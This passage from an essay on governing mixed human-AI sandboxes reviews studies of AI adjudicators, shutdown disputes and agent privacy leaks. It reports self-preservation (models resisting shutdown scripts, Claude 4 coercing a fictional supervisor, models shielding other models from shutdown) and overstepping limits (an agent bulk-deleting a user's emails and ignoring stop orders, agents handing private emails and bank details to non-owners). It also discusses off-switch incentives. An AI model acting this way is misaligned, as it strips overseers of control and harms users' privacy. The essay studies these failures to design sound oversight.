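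Wang and colleagues ran each version six times. Without law, the workers' welfare averaged 58.75. These workers did slightly better at first than workers with a legal system, because strikes and sabotage forced the company to make concessions. The company then offered bonuses to individual workers. It tried this eight times, and in seven cases fewer than two workers kept protesting.

In the version where law could develop from nothing, welfare averaged 67.52. The company ignored the first lawsuits, since no law applied to them. In the second month the legislature began to close loopholes, and each time the company looked for another way to cut costs. Once the legislature had closed the common loopholes, the workers' position stabilised.

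Two other changes made the courts less useful to the workers. In a corrupt version, any ruling or law that favoured them had a 70 percent chance of being reversed. The workers' lawsuits fell from 7 to 3.7 per run, while the company's rose from 0.8 to 4.3. In a version that began with basic labour protections, charging workers $200 to sue and counting the filing as a day's absence lowered their welfare from 74.72 to 69.63.

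Wang and colleagues conclude that a transparent and adaptive legal system protects vulnerable people better. Their evidence on adaptation is suggestive. If the spread they report describes differences between runs, the gain from having a legal system is about one and a half standard errors and the loss from court costs is about one, so either could be due to chance. The rise in the company's lawsuits is much clearer. The stronger party used the courts to suppress the weaker one when the courts were on its side, so a large number of lawsuits doesn't show that a court protects anyone.

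None of these comparisons varies transparency on its own. To test its effect, an experimenter could let workers read the law in some runs and hide it in others while the judge applied the same rules. Changing who plays the judge would also help, because one model, DeepSeek-Chat, made the decisions for the company, the workers and the legal system. If it misunderstood a law, both parties and the judge might do so in the same way.

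### AI models and people on the same cases

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. The experiment simulated an appeal in a war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students had shown the same pattern, while the judges had responded to sympathy. Posner and Saran tried to prompt GPT-4o to act more like the judges, but failed.

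This does not show who judged better, because people disagree about how much sympathy should count. Debt collection cases are more useful here, since a claim either includes the required documents or it doesn't. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check real claims filed in Los Angeles. In a default judgment, the court decides for the plaintiff because the defendant never responded. The study compared students working alone with students who saw an AI system's recommendations and quotations from the case file.

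Students who used the AI system were right about the legal requirements 5.3 percentage points more often than unaided students and took about 26 percent less time. The AI system alone was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements. Students who used it were more accurate than the system alone on six of the seven, though Worledge and colleagues did not show that this further gain was statistically significant. Students who used the system caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided.

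*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) studied mediators, who help the parties agree but can't impose a decision. In the experiment, 164 people each played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey with a buyer played by GPT-4o. The two sides argued about a refund, an apology and the bad reviews they had posted about each other. The mediator was either GPT-5 or a person recruited online, and some disputes had no mediator.

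| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Person | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences could easily be chance (p = 0.53). GPT-5's messages had a clearer effect on sellers' tempers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sellers' negative emotion fell from 0.24 before the messages to 0.18 after them. It did not fall significantly after messages from human mediators. Mediators tend to step in when people are angry, and that anger might fade anyway, so Hale and Gratch also looked at unmediated disputes at the points where the AI would have stepped in. Negative emotion did not fall significantly there either. However, a different AI model scored the emotions, and its ratings of anger agreed only moderately with people's.

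GPT-5 also suggested a trade-off at 38 percent of its opportunities, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators. This may have helped when the two sides cared about different things, but the evidence for larger joint gains is borderline (p = 0.056). The human mediators were novices, and all mediators could see both sides' stated priorities, which real mediators often have to discover. The sellers did not learn until afterwards which participants were AI, so the study did not test whether people would accept a mediator they knew was an AI.

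### A minimal court

A small sandbox can test an adjudicator in six steps. Suppose people and agents share a budget of model credits, and each member may use 10 a day. Mara, a human member, complains that an agent used 50 on Tuesday.

| Step | What happens | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Mara names the rule and asks the agent to return 40 credits | Some victims never complain |
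| Access to the log | Both sides see Tuesday's spending | The record is incomplete, or one side can't use it |
| Reply | The agent shows that 30 credits paid for a briefing the organisers had switched on | The adjudicator ignores a valid defence |
| Reasoned decision | The adjudicator cites the rule and the log, and orders the agent to return 10 credits | The stated reasons did not determine the verdict |
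| Remedy | The software deducts 10 credits from the agent's next allowance | Nobody carries out the order, or breaking the rule still pays |
| Appeal | A different adjudicator reviews the case | The reviewer repeats the original error |

Experimenters can use the log to count breaches that nobody complained about. If agents report nine out of ten breaches that harm them and people report only two out of ten, the court mostly serves agents, even if its verdicts are fair. Access to the log can also be unequal in practice, because an agent can search thousands of entries in seconds. A person may need a search tool or an agent of their own. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) raises a similar concern, that parties who understand AI could gain an unfair advantage over those who don't.

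To test whether a defendant's reply affects the verdict, experimenters can have the same case decided with and without it. If a valid defence never changes the verdict, the hearing has no purpose. Real debt cases show what can go wrong when a court hears only one side. In Los Angeles, only 6 percent of defendants respond to debt collection suits. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments that the court had granted and found that 4 percent should have been denied and another 10 percent should have been for less money.

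A model's reasons need a separate test, because it can write a convincing explanation that had nothing to do with its choice. Eric Posner made this point in a 2026 lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* An experimenter can delete the log entry cited as decisive and run the case again. If the verdict stays the same, that entry was probably not decisive. Checking quotations, as the software in the debt study did, catches invented evidence but doesn't show whether real evidence affected the verdict.

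For the remedy, experimenters should check the agent's balance instead of trusting the order. Emergence World's administrator recorded a new resident as created when it had never appeared. The size of the penalty matters as well. If a breach brings a gain G and leads to a penalty with probability q, a party that cares only about credits will be deterred when

q × penalty > G

In Mara's case, G is 10 credits. If half of such breaches lead to a penalty, an agent that only has to return the 10 credits still makes an average profit of 5. To make the breach unprofitable on average, the penalty would have to make the agent pay more than 20 credits in total.

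Experimenters can test the appeals process by inserting known errors into some first decisions and counting how many the reviewer corrects. An appeal against being switched off would also need a rule on whether the agent keeps running until the appeal is decided.

### Swapping the labels

An adjudicator could pass all of these tests and still favour either people or agents. Suppose experimenters prepare 100 disputes, each between a party labelled "human" and a party labelled "AI". The adjudicator decides every dispute twice, with only the labels swapped the second time.

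In 84 disputes, the same party wins both times. In 12, whichever party is labelled human wins, and in 4, whichever is labelled AI wins. Parties labelled human therefore win 54 percent of the 200 decisions.

Only the 16 disputes in which the verdict changed bear on the direction of any bias. If the adjudicator had no preference, each of them would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, is

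p = 2 × (1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536 ≈ 0.08

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 12, 13, 14, 15 or 16 heads in 16 tosses, and 65,536 is the number of possible sequences. By the usual threshold of 0.05, this result is not enough to establish a bias, but it is not evidence of neutrality either. Even if the adjudicator's changed verdicts favoured the human label three times out of four in the long run, a test on 16 changed verdicts would detect this only about 40 percent of the time. With 32 changed verdicts, the chance would rise to about 74 percent.

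Some verdicts may change only because an AI model can answer the same question differently each time. Experimenters should therefore also run each dispute twice with the same labels to see how often this happens. They should rewrite both parties' statements in a common style too, since an adjudicator may recognise an AI's prose however it is labelled. The rules must treat people and agents alike, because otherwise a verdict that changes with the labels could be correct under those rules.

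Worledge and colleagues ran a similar test on their debt assistant. They replaced the defendant's name in 155 cases with names associated with different races and genders, and ran each case eight times. Average accuracy differed between groups by less than 0.8 percentage points, and an equivalence test ruled out differences larger than two points. This is good evidence that the names hardly affected accuracy. But accuracy can be equal even if one group wrongly wins as often as another wrongly loses, so a sandbox court should also report which groups its errors favour.

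### Should an AI decide?

Speed is a strong argument for AI judges when the parties are agents. At Edge Esmeralda, agents negotiated introductions within seconds, while their owners took hours to accept them. A human judge could not keep up with disputes arising at that pace. Posner's lecture mentions AI arbitration platforms, including one from the American Arbitration Association, that promise much faster and cheaper decisions. The debt study supports a more modest claim, because a person still made each decision and saved about a quarter of the time.

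One argument for consistency in courts comes from the flaws of human judges. The review *Man and machine* (2026) describes evidence that judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk of crime nearly as often as those with a 48 percent risk. In an experiment that Posner described, judges disagreed about which jurisdiction's law applied and sometimes made mistakes, while AI models applied the rules correctly every time. People also seem to value consistency. Respondents to the survey experiment in *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* found an AI adjudicator more acceptable if it always gave the same output for the same input, though they also wanted it to understand the parties' feelings.

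*The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) argues that the more strictly a model follows formal consistency, the more likely it is to depart from substantive justice. One reply is that people can spot and change a rule that keeps producing unjust results, which is easier in a sandbox than in a country. But consistency also lets anyone who finds a weakness in the adjudicator exploit it repeatedly.

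Shared blind spots are a more serious problem. Suppose the original adjudicator and the one hearing appeals each get 10 percent of cases wrong. Both will be wrong in 1 percent of cases if their errors are independent, but in 10 percent if they always fail on the same cases, and then appeals won't correct any errors. An adjudicator may also share a blind spot with an AI party and find that party's bad argument convincing. Using a model from another developer may help, but different models can learn the same mistakes from similar training data. Experimenters can measure how often adjudicators make the same errors by testing them on cases with known answers. A human reviewer is likely to make different errors if the reviewer doesn't just accept what the AI recommends.

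Most evidence on legitimacy comes from people who had no case before the court. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, an older set of experiments by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, found that people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human one. A hearing and a more understandable decision narrowed the gap, so the reply and the reasons in the minimal court may matter for acceptance as well as accuracy. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), respondents gave an average of 3.28 out of 5 when asked whether the benefits of AI mediation outweigh its risks, which is lukewarm support. *For Me or Against Me?* found that how fair people consider an AI decision-maker, compared with a human one, depends on whether the decision favours them, so researchers should pay most attention to the views of people who lose their cases.

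A sandbox can use real stakes to measure how much people distrust court decisions made by AIs and by humans. Experimenters could tell some losing parties that an AI decided their case and others that a person did, keep the verdict and reasons identical, and offer everyone a new hearing before a person for a small fee. The share of losers who pay would be more convincing evidence of distrust than ratings on a five-point scale.

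Some objections to AI judges would remain even if losers accepted the verdicts. Posner wants people to decide cases where both sides' arguments are about equally strong: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". That is a good reason to have people decide when a rule is unclear or a remedy can't be undone. An AI adjudicator with an appeal to a person is a reasonable choice for a dispute over 10 credits, where the log shows most of the facts and the software can reverse the payment.

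## Disputes over switching an agent off

In a shutdown dispute, people or agents disagree over whether an agent should stop or who may decide. The stakes depend on the kind of stop, because a paused agent can resume within seconds, while deletion may be permanent. A court therefore can't always reverse a mistaken shutdown as it could return 10 credits taken by mistake.

### Pausing, suspending and deleting

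A paused agent stops acting for a short time but keeps its memory, tasks and permissions. A suspended agent stays off until somebody decides to restore it, and the software keeps its state (its memory, instructions and unfinished work). Deletion destroys that state. The underlying model usually remains because other agents run on it, but a new agent on the same model would have no record of the old one's promises.

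A sandbox should have different rules for each. This is one possible set for people and agents who work together:

| | Who may order it | Who may object | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Any person whom the agent's actions affect | The agent's principal | The agent stays off, and restarts after an hour unless someone orders a suspension |
| Suspension | The person on duty for the sandbox | The principal and anyone who relies on the agent | The agent stays off, and a person takes over urgent tasks |
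| Deletion | An adjudicator, after a hearing | The same people | The agent stays suspended until any appeal is over |

Almost anyone may order a pause because a mistaken one does little harm. But a seller could pause a rival's agent every hour, so the rules should limit how often one person can do it. Separating the three also settles some disputes early. If someone wants an agent to stop sending messages and its principal fears losing months of the agent's memory, a pause satisfies both.

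### Why a helpful agent might object

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models an agent whose goal is to benefit a person but which is unsure whether a planned action would do so. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, and stopping is worth 0. The agent can then expect:

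- acting at once: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8
- deferring to a perfect overseer: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
- deferring to an overseer who errs a fifth of the time: 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 7

The perfect overseer stops only the bad actions, while the fallible one blocks a fifth of the good actions and lets through a fifth of the bad ones. If the overseer's error rate is e, deferring is worth 9 − 10e, so the agent does better by deferring only if e is below 10 percent. A dispute can therefore arise even if the agent has no wish to survive, as long as it believes that the person will make more mistakes than it will.

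A stop order also gives the agent new information. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes this point in response to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that prefers the likely results of staying on will try to prevent its shutdown. Thorstad replies that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running unless someone asks it to stop, either because it cares about the person's wishes or because the request suggests that something is wrong.

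The example shows the limits of the second reason. Out of 1,000 planned actions, 900 are good and 100 are bad. The fallible overseer stops 180 of the good ones and 80 of the bad ones, so a stop order raises the chance that the action is bad from 10 percent to about 31 percent. Continuing would still be worth 3.8 on average, so the agent would still have a reason to object. If a bad action were worth −100 instead of −10, continuing after a stop order would be worth about −24, and an agent acting in the person's interests should stop.

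This all relies on the agent's estimate that 90 percent of its actions are good, which may be wrong. If only half are good, acting at once is worth 0 and deferring to the same fallible overseer is worth 3. Deferring loses 1 if the agent's estimate is right and gains 3 if it is this badly wrong. A designer who thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that the agent is this overconfident should make it defer to the off switch even when it disagrees.

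The model also leaves out most of what people would argue about in a mixed society. It has only one person, whose interests the agent shares, whereas the members of a sandbox may want different things, and whoever orders a stop may benefit from it. Nobody in the model can ask for an explanation before deciding. The model assumes that stopping is always as good as never having started, although half-finished work can be worse than none, and it doesn't distinguish a pause from a deletion.

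### Resistance or confusion?

The most detailed test that Thorstad discusses is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. A model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the researchers told it that the next use of this command would start a shutdown script. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models in the test, all of which now have successors, were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. They resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

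Thorstad doesn't find the resistance surprising, because the models had instructions to finish a task and none to allow the shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues then added a sentence telling the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67 percent when they made clear that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, but fell to 2 percent when they gave the shutdown priority over any other instruction.

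Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, made the request even clearer. According to Thorstad, they told three leading models that they could shut themselves down by asking for the next task, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the models were being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. This second result is the best evidence against a survival motive, because that explanation would have given a model that wanted to survive more reason to resist.

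Confusion doesn't explain everything either. Telling Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if the task went unfinished left little doubt about which took priority, yet it hardly changed the model's behaviour. In another experiment that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 tried to coerce a fictional supervisor into cancelling its shutdown, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He argues that the maths test offers little support for this claim because the task involved no significant harm, the test was a single study of one task, and one model caused most of the trouble that remained after clearer instructions. His criticism of the larger claim is fair, but people in a sandbox have a more immediate problem, since they may have to stop an agent in a hurry and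 can't be expected to find the perfect wording.

Fortune (2026) described such a case in March. Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave, had told her own agent not to act without her approval. It started deleting her emails in bulk anyway and ignored her repeated instructions to stop, so she had to cut it off by force. The agent later admitted breaking her instruction, but we can't tell from an admission written afterwards why it carried on. Whatever the reason, Yue needed a switch that worked without the agent's cooperation.

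Anyone trying to fix an agent that resists shutdown needs to know why it resists. An experimenter could compare a shutdown with an equally disruptive interruption that leaves the agent running. The next command would switch the agent off in half the sessions, and in the other half it would end the maths problems and start a dull filing task. An agent that tries equally hard to avoid both is probably protecting its task. If it resists only the shutdown, self-preservation is a more likely explanation.

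Carissa Cullen and colleagues are trying to train agents to have no motive to resist being switched off. Their agents learn to do as well as they can in whatever time they get, without preferring short or long games. The researchers tested them in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can prolong the game by pressing a button. The trained agents chose almost at random between short and long games, and did nearly as well as possible in each.

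Thorstad objects that longer runs are often better for people too. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one 10, a perfectly neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary agent can always choose the long game and collect 10. A sandbox can avoid this loss if its software cuts off the agent's tools from outside and the agent cannot access the switch.

### People who hesitate

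An off switch only works if someone is willing to use it. In a 2018 laboratory study by Aike Horstmann and colleagues, 85 people each did tasks with a small humanoid robot and then learned that they could switch it off if they liked. The robot begged 43 of them not to, and 13 of those people left it on. People hesitated longest when the robot had behaved like a machine until then, perhaps because the plea didn't fit their impression of it.

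The participants had no duty to switch the robot off and no reason to think it was doing harm, so we can't conclude that 30 percent of people would leave a dangerous agent running. A software agent also has no body or frightened voice, though it may have much more information about its user than the robot had. But the study shows that an objection can influence the person at the switch even when it contains no relevant information, which is a reason to hear objections after switching the agent off and to have somebody else judge them.

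### An agent that voted for its own removal

Residents of Emergence World could vote to delete an agent. The best-known case is that of Mira, the behaviour analyst in the multi-vendor town, who was instructed to run social experiments on the others. Mira was one of two agents responsible for most of the town's violence. According to SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation*, Mira and Flora had labelled each other romantic partners before their arson spree. Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026) reports that their relationship later broke down and that Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, calling this a last act of agency that would preserve the coherence of its existence.

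Verdict quotes the company's description of the case as the "first recorded instance of an AI agent choosing to self-terminate". That description leaves out the others' votes. If Mira's vote decided the matter, the others had fallen one vote short of the required 70 percent, and Mira could have stayed by voting no. The group therefore deleted Mira with Mira's consent. Akkil and colleagues explain the rules in their paper but do not discuss the vote, so the details come from the company's publicity and the press.

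The prompt told every agent that its ultimate goal was to live, explore and thrive, so Mira was not simply following orders in voting for its own removal. But the town's constitution encouraged agents to take part in such votes by making not participating a breach of civic duty, even when the vote was on the agent's own removal. The prompt also invited agents to record their deepest beliefs as a "soul", and a language model with a dramatic history in its memory may write a dramatic ending. Agents in Rehm's fishery also voted for their own removal, and there one paragraph in the prompt could make such consent common or rare.

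An experimenter could test how firm Mira's choice was by restoring a copy from just before the vote and repeating the ballot 50 times, with neutral wording and the options in varying order. If the copy voted for removal 48 times, that would suggest a stable response to its situation, though not a wish to die. If it did so only 20 times, the decisive vote was largely chance.

The town's original constitution has no stage between the vote and the deletion where anyone could have checked this. Under the rules in the table above, Mira would have stayed suspended until a reviewer had looked at the case. An agent's consent shouldn't be enough to skip that review when a different prompt might have produced a refusal.

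### Stop first, appeal afterwards

A sandbox can make the stop immediate and still give people a chance to reverse it:

1. An authorised person orders the stop and gives a short reason.
2. The software blocks the agent's tools at once, without waiting for the agent to respond.
3. The software saves the agent's state and the log, and tells the principal. A person takes over anything urgent.
4. The principal has two days to appeal to someone other than the person who ordered the stop.
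5. The reviewer restores the agent, restores it with fewer permissions, extends the suspension or refers the case for deletion.

The hearing can follow the stages of the minimal court. Researchers have reported that some AI models act to keep other models from being shut down, so the reviewer should be a person.

A suspended agent can't argue its own case. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent that published several angry blog posts after Wikipedia's editors banned it, insisting that its edits had cited verifiable sources. It could complain because the ban only kept it out of Wikipedia and left it running elsewhere. After a full shutdown, the reviewer could start a copy from the saved state with no tools or outside connection, question it, and switch it off again.

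Saving an agent's state doesn't make a stop fully reversible, because a buyer may go elsewhere before the agent is restored. The opposite approach is a stay pending appeal, in which the shutdown order has no effect until the reviewer decides. This protects people who rely on a sound agent, but it also lets a faulty one keep running.

Which approach costs less depends on how often stop orders are wrong. Let w be the share of wrongful orders, b the value that a sound agent produces per hour, and h the damage that a faulty one does per hour. Stopping first is cheaper on average when

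(1 − w) × h > w × b

Suppose a sound agent produces 5 credits an hour, a faulty one destroys 20, and 30 percent of stop orders are wrong. Stopping the agent during a 24-hour appeal loses an average of 36 credits per order, while letting it run loses 336. At these rates, letting it run loses less only if more than 80 percent of orders are wrong.

The length of the appeal can affect this comparison only when gains and losses build up unevenly, which they often do. For example, an agent can delete an archive in the first minute of a stay. A stay also gives a faulty agent a reason to drag out the appeal. But stopping an agent that heats a greenhouse could kill the plants overnight, so a simple program should be ready to hold the temperature. For such tasks, a partial stay that leaves the agent only the one tool it needs may be best.

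### What to record

To compare the two procedures, experimenters could give half of the agents a planted fault, such as a wrong spending limit, and assign groups at random to stop first or to allow a stay. Because the experimenters know which agents are faulty, they also know which stop orders are right. They should record:

- **Time to stop**, in two parts. The time from the first visible sign of a fault to the order shows how long people hesitate. The time from the order to the agent's last action shows how well the switch works. The slowest cases matter more than the average.
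- **Reversals**, meaning the share of stops that the reviewer overturns, alongside the share that were actually wrong. A low reversal rate could mean that people order stops carefully or that the appeals are useless.
- **The cost of wrongful stops**, including missed deals, unfinished work and the hours people spend getting a restored agent going again. Experimenters should note who bears this cost and who ordered the stop.
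- **Damage after the order**, which will mostly occur under a stay.

Reviewers should also check some stops that nobody appealed. A principal who finds an appeal too much trouble may start a new agent instead, and a wrongful stop would then never appear among the reversals.

The experimenters could test the lesson of the robot study in the same sandbox. In some groups the agent could object before the person presses the switch, and in others only afterwards. If early objections delay justified stops as much as wrongful ones, people are responding to the fact that the agent objected and not to the reasons it gave.

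### Should the agent be able to appeal?

Standing is the right to bring a case in one's own name. In the procedure above only the principal has it, but there are good arguments for giving it to the agent too. The principal may be on holiday, may not care, or may be the person who ordered the stop. The agent may be the only one who knows why it acted as it did, and it may have a valid defence, as in Mara's case. If AI systems have interests of their own, which philosophers dispute, deleting one by mistake could also be an irreversible wrong.

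The case against standing is partly practical. Agents can write appeals much faster than people can judge them, so a thousand suspended agents could keep reviewers busy for months. Appeals would also give some people a second voice, because a principal can instruct an agent to always object. An agent's words are weak evidence of what it wants, since a small change to the prompt may reverse them. If those words also move people as the robot's plea did, the most persuasive agents would stay on, whether or not they were safe.

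For now, it makes more sense to treat the agent as a witness than as a party to the dispute. The reviewer can question a copy of the agent, but only a person can appeal, and every deletion gets a review even if nobody asks. This protects against the worst mistakes without anyone having to decide first whether agents have interests.

A sandbox could still test giving agents standing, the right to appeal a decision to stop them. Experimenters would let agents appeal in half of the cases and count the wrongful stops that came to light only because the agent complained. They would compare that number with the hours reviewers spent on hopeless appeals. If agents often caught mistakes that their principals had missed, they should have standing for that reason alone.

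## Private information in a shared workspace

A reviewer who questions a copy of a suspended agent may learn far more than the case requires, because the agent's memory can contain private information about everyone it has dealt with. The personal agents at Edge Esmeralda knew things about their owners that other residents did not. When several people can talk to the same agent, it must decide what it may tell each of them.

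### Two weeks with six agents

For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six AI agents in a laboratory and let twenty AI researchers interact with them for two weeks in February. The agents had email accounts, files, memory that persisted between conversations, and broad control over their own virtual machines. They talked to people and to one another on Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, both of which now have successors. Each agent had an owner, who configured it and could change its permissions, and everyone else was a non-owner.

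This mixed society was unusual because the researchers were invited to try to break the agents. The paper's eleven case studies therefore show that certain failures can happen, but give no estimate of how often they would.

In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash obtained a list of 124 emails from its mailbox, with senders and subject lines. Most of the emails had nothing to do with him. Ash then gave him the full text of nine emails that didn't concern him.

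In another case, the researchers invented an owner for an agent called Jarvis and planted a bank account number, a Social Security number and medical details in the owner's mailbox. Jarvis disclosed all three to a non-owner. It had refused to give out the Social Security number on another occasion, so it did not protect the number consistently. It was more resistant to changing data than to revealing it, and repeatedly refused to alter the account number in the stored emails.

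Ash also disclosed information nobody had asked for. It published an account of its first week on Discord and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and named six researchers without their consent.

Shapira and colleagues leave open who was responsible for the disclosures, but the candidates they name include the person who asked, the owner, the developers of the agent software and the company behind the model. In this study, the people who set up the agents had the best chance to prevent the disclosures. The makers of OpenClaw, the software the agents ran on, warn that it isn't meant for several users and that untrusted people should not have direct access to an agent's channels. The researchers deliberately ignored this advice. Outside an experiment, a person who tricks an agent into revealing someone's bank details should also be held responsible, but this doesn't excuse whoever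 gave strangers access to the agent. People running a sandbox can avoid this dispute by naming a responsible person for each agent before the experiment starts.

### When a message may pass

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains what went wrong without dividing all information into secret and public. As *Loose Lips* (2026) summarises it, sharing information violates privacy only when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists the five things those norms depend on: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared.

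Suppose Lena's agent writes, "Lena's appointment at the heart clinic has moved to Thursday at 10." The agent can properly send this to Lena, because she gave it access to her calendar so that it would remind her of such things. It would be improper to send the same message to Tom, the neighbour who shares her car. The sender, the subject and the type of information would be the same, but the recipient would be different and Lena never agreed to share the information with him. The agent can tell Tom that Lena will have the car on Thursday morning, which he needs to know, without mentioning the clinic. If Lena then asks the agent to explain the change to Tom, sending him the original message becomes proper, because the terms on which she shares the information have changed, even though nothing else has.

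The same is true of the planted bank details. They were in an email about a refund for a pair of shoes. A shop needs an account number to pay a refund, but the stranger who got the details from Jarvis had no such need for them.

The theory does not specify the norms, and people disagree about them. Inferring them from what participants usually share is risky with AI agents. According to *Got a Secret?* (2026), agents that see other agents disclose sensitive details become more likely to treat such details as shareable. A leak could then count as normal because leaks had become common. It is safer to write the norms down before the first session and to record any change the participants agree on.

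### Two rates that belong together

With norms in place, an experimenter can sort requests into proper and improper ones and calculate two rates:

disclosure rate = improper requests that led to disclosure / all improper requests

fulfilment rate = proper requests met / all proper requests

Neither means much without the other. In this invented example, four agents each receive 40 improper and 60 proper requests:

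| Agent | Improper requests that led to disclosure | Proper requests met |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Cautious | 1 (2.5%) | 42 (70%) |
| Relaxed | 4 (10%) | 54 (90%) |
| Answers everything | 40 (100%) | 60 (100%) |

The agent that refuses everything has a perfect disclosure rate, but it won't tell Lena when her own appointment is. Combining the rates into one score can hide this failure. If the score is the share of all requests handled correctly, this agent gets 40 percent here, but it would get 95 percent in a test with 95 improper requests and five proper ones.

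The relaxed agent makes three more improper disclosures than the cautious one but meets 12 more proper requests, so the cautious agent is better only if an improper disclosure does more than four times as much harm as an unmet proper request. That is easy to believe for medical records but probably isn't true for the location of a shared car.

The disclosure rate can also understate how much private information an agent reveals. If each request succeeds 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, a person who asks ten times has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A request that exposes 124 emails counts the same as one that exposes a single subject line. Ash's post about the six researchers would not count at all, because it did not answer a request. Experimenters should therefore also report how many items an agent disclosed and how many of those nobody had requested.

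### Leaks among colleagues

An agent can disclose private information even when nobody is trying to obtain it. In an example from *AgentCIScope* (2026), an HR employee asks an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent finds a sensitive background check and includes it, although the manager doesn't need it.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) measured such leaks in 265 invented workplace scenarios. In each one, a simulated team shares a system of AI agents and must reach a decision, such as whether a patient can leave hospital. The scenario specifies which facts the decision requires and which team members may know each fact. Nobody attacks the system, no real people take part, and every task can be solved without revealing anything improperly.

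The researchers compared a single agent that sees everything with two arrangements in which each user has an agent that sees only that user's data. These agents send all messages through a coordinator in one arrangement and contact each other directly in the other. All the agents had strong instructions to protect privacy. The table shows the results for two of the eight models.

| Arrangement | Model | Inappropriate facts shared | Facts that reached the wrong user | Required facts gathered | Tasks solved |
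|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 100% by definition | 98.7% | 83.3% |
| Single agent | GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 100% by definition | 90.6% | 76.3% |
| Coordinator | Claude Fable 5.1 | 18.1% | 13.0% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| Coordinator | GPT-6 Astra | 15.6% | 16.6% | 78.4% | 33.7% |
| Direct contact | Claude Fable 5.1 | 11.4% | 10.2% | 67.5% | 71.1% |
| Direct contact | GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 13.1% | 69.4% | 41.9% |

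Dividing up the data reduced leaks, but the agents also solved fewer tasks, and the size of this drop differed greatly between models. With direct contact, Fable and Astra leaked about equally and gathered about the same number of required facts, but Fable solved 71 percent of the tasks and Astra 42 percent.

Gupta and colleagues counted a fact as leaked if it was revealed in any of three runs, but averaged task success over the runs, so the table makes leaks look more frequent than they would be in a single run. The labels are also partly a matter of judgement. Human annotators agreed with 86.5 percent of the labels on whether a fact was appropriate to the task and 80.6 percent of those on who may know it.

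The agents rarely shared personal facts that were irrelevant to the task. A closer analysis of GPT-5.6 Sol as a single agent found that it shared only 0.2 percent of these facts. But it shared 35.7 percent of the private details attached to a useful fact, such as the medical reason for an absence, and 42.9 percent of the facts that looked relevant but should not have influenced the decision. The agents seem to decide whether to share a fact based on whether it might help with the task, which is only part of what contextual integrity requires.

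An experimenter who checks only agents' messages can also mistake a rise in leaks for an improvement in privacy. Giving the directly connected Sol agents private and shared memory helped them gather more of the required facts and reduced inappropriate disclosures in their messages. But the share of facts that reached the wrong user rose from 15–28 percent to 36–50 percent, depending on the privacy instructions, because the agents now stored facts where other users' agents could read them.

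*AgentSocialBench* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) tested eight models as agents that each serve one simulated person and deal with other people and their agents. Detailed privacy instructions, which included vague phrases to use in place of private facts, sharply reduced full disclosures but increased hints in some kinds of conversation. For example, an agent that would otherwise have said nothing about its user's diet mentioned "health considerations that affect meal choices". Part of this increase may come from the scoring, because the benchmark elsewhere lists a very similar phrase as an acceptable substitute for a diagnosis. Task success rates hardly changed, so more privacy doesn't always make agents less useful.

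### The experimenters' own logs

Experimenters who want to catch leaks have to record what the agents tell people, so the record contains any leaked information. If Lena's agent tells Tom about the heart clinic, everyone who reads the log learns about it too. In contextual integrity terms, the experimenters are another recipient of the information, and so is the public if the experimenters publish the log.

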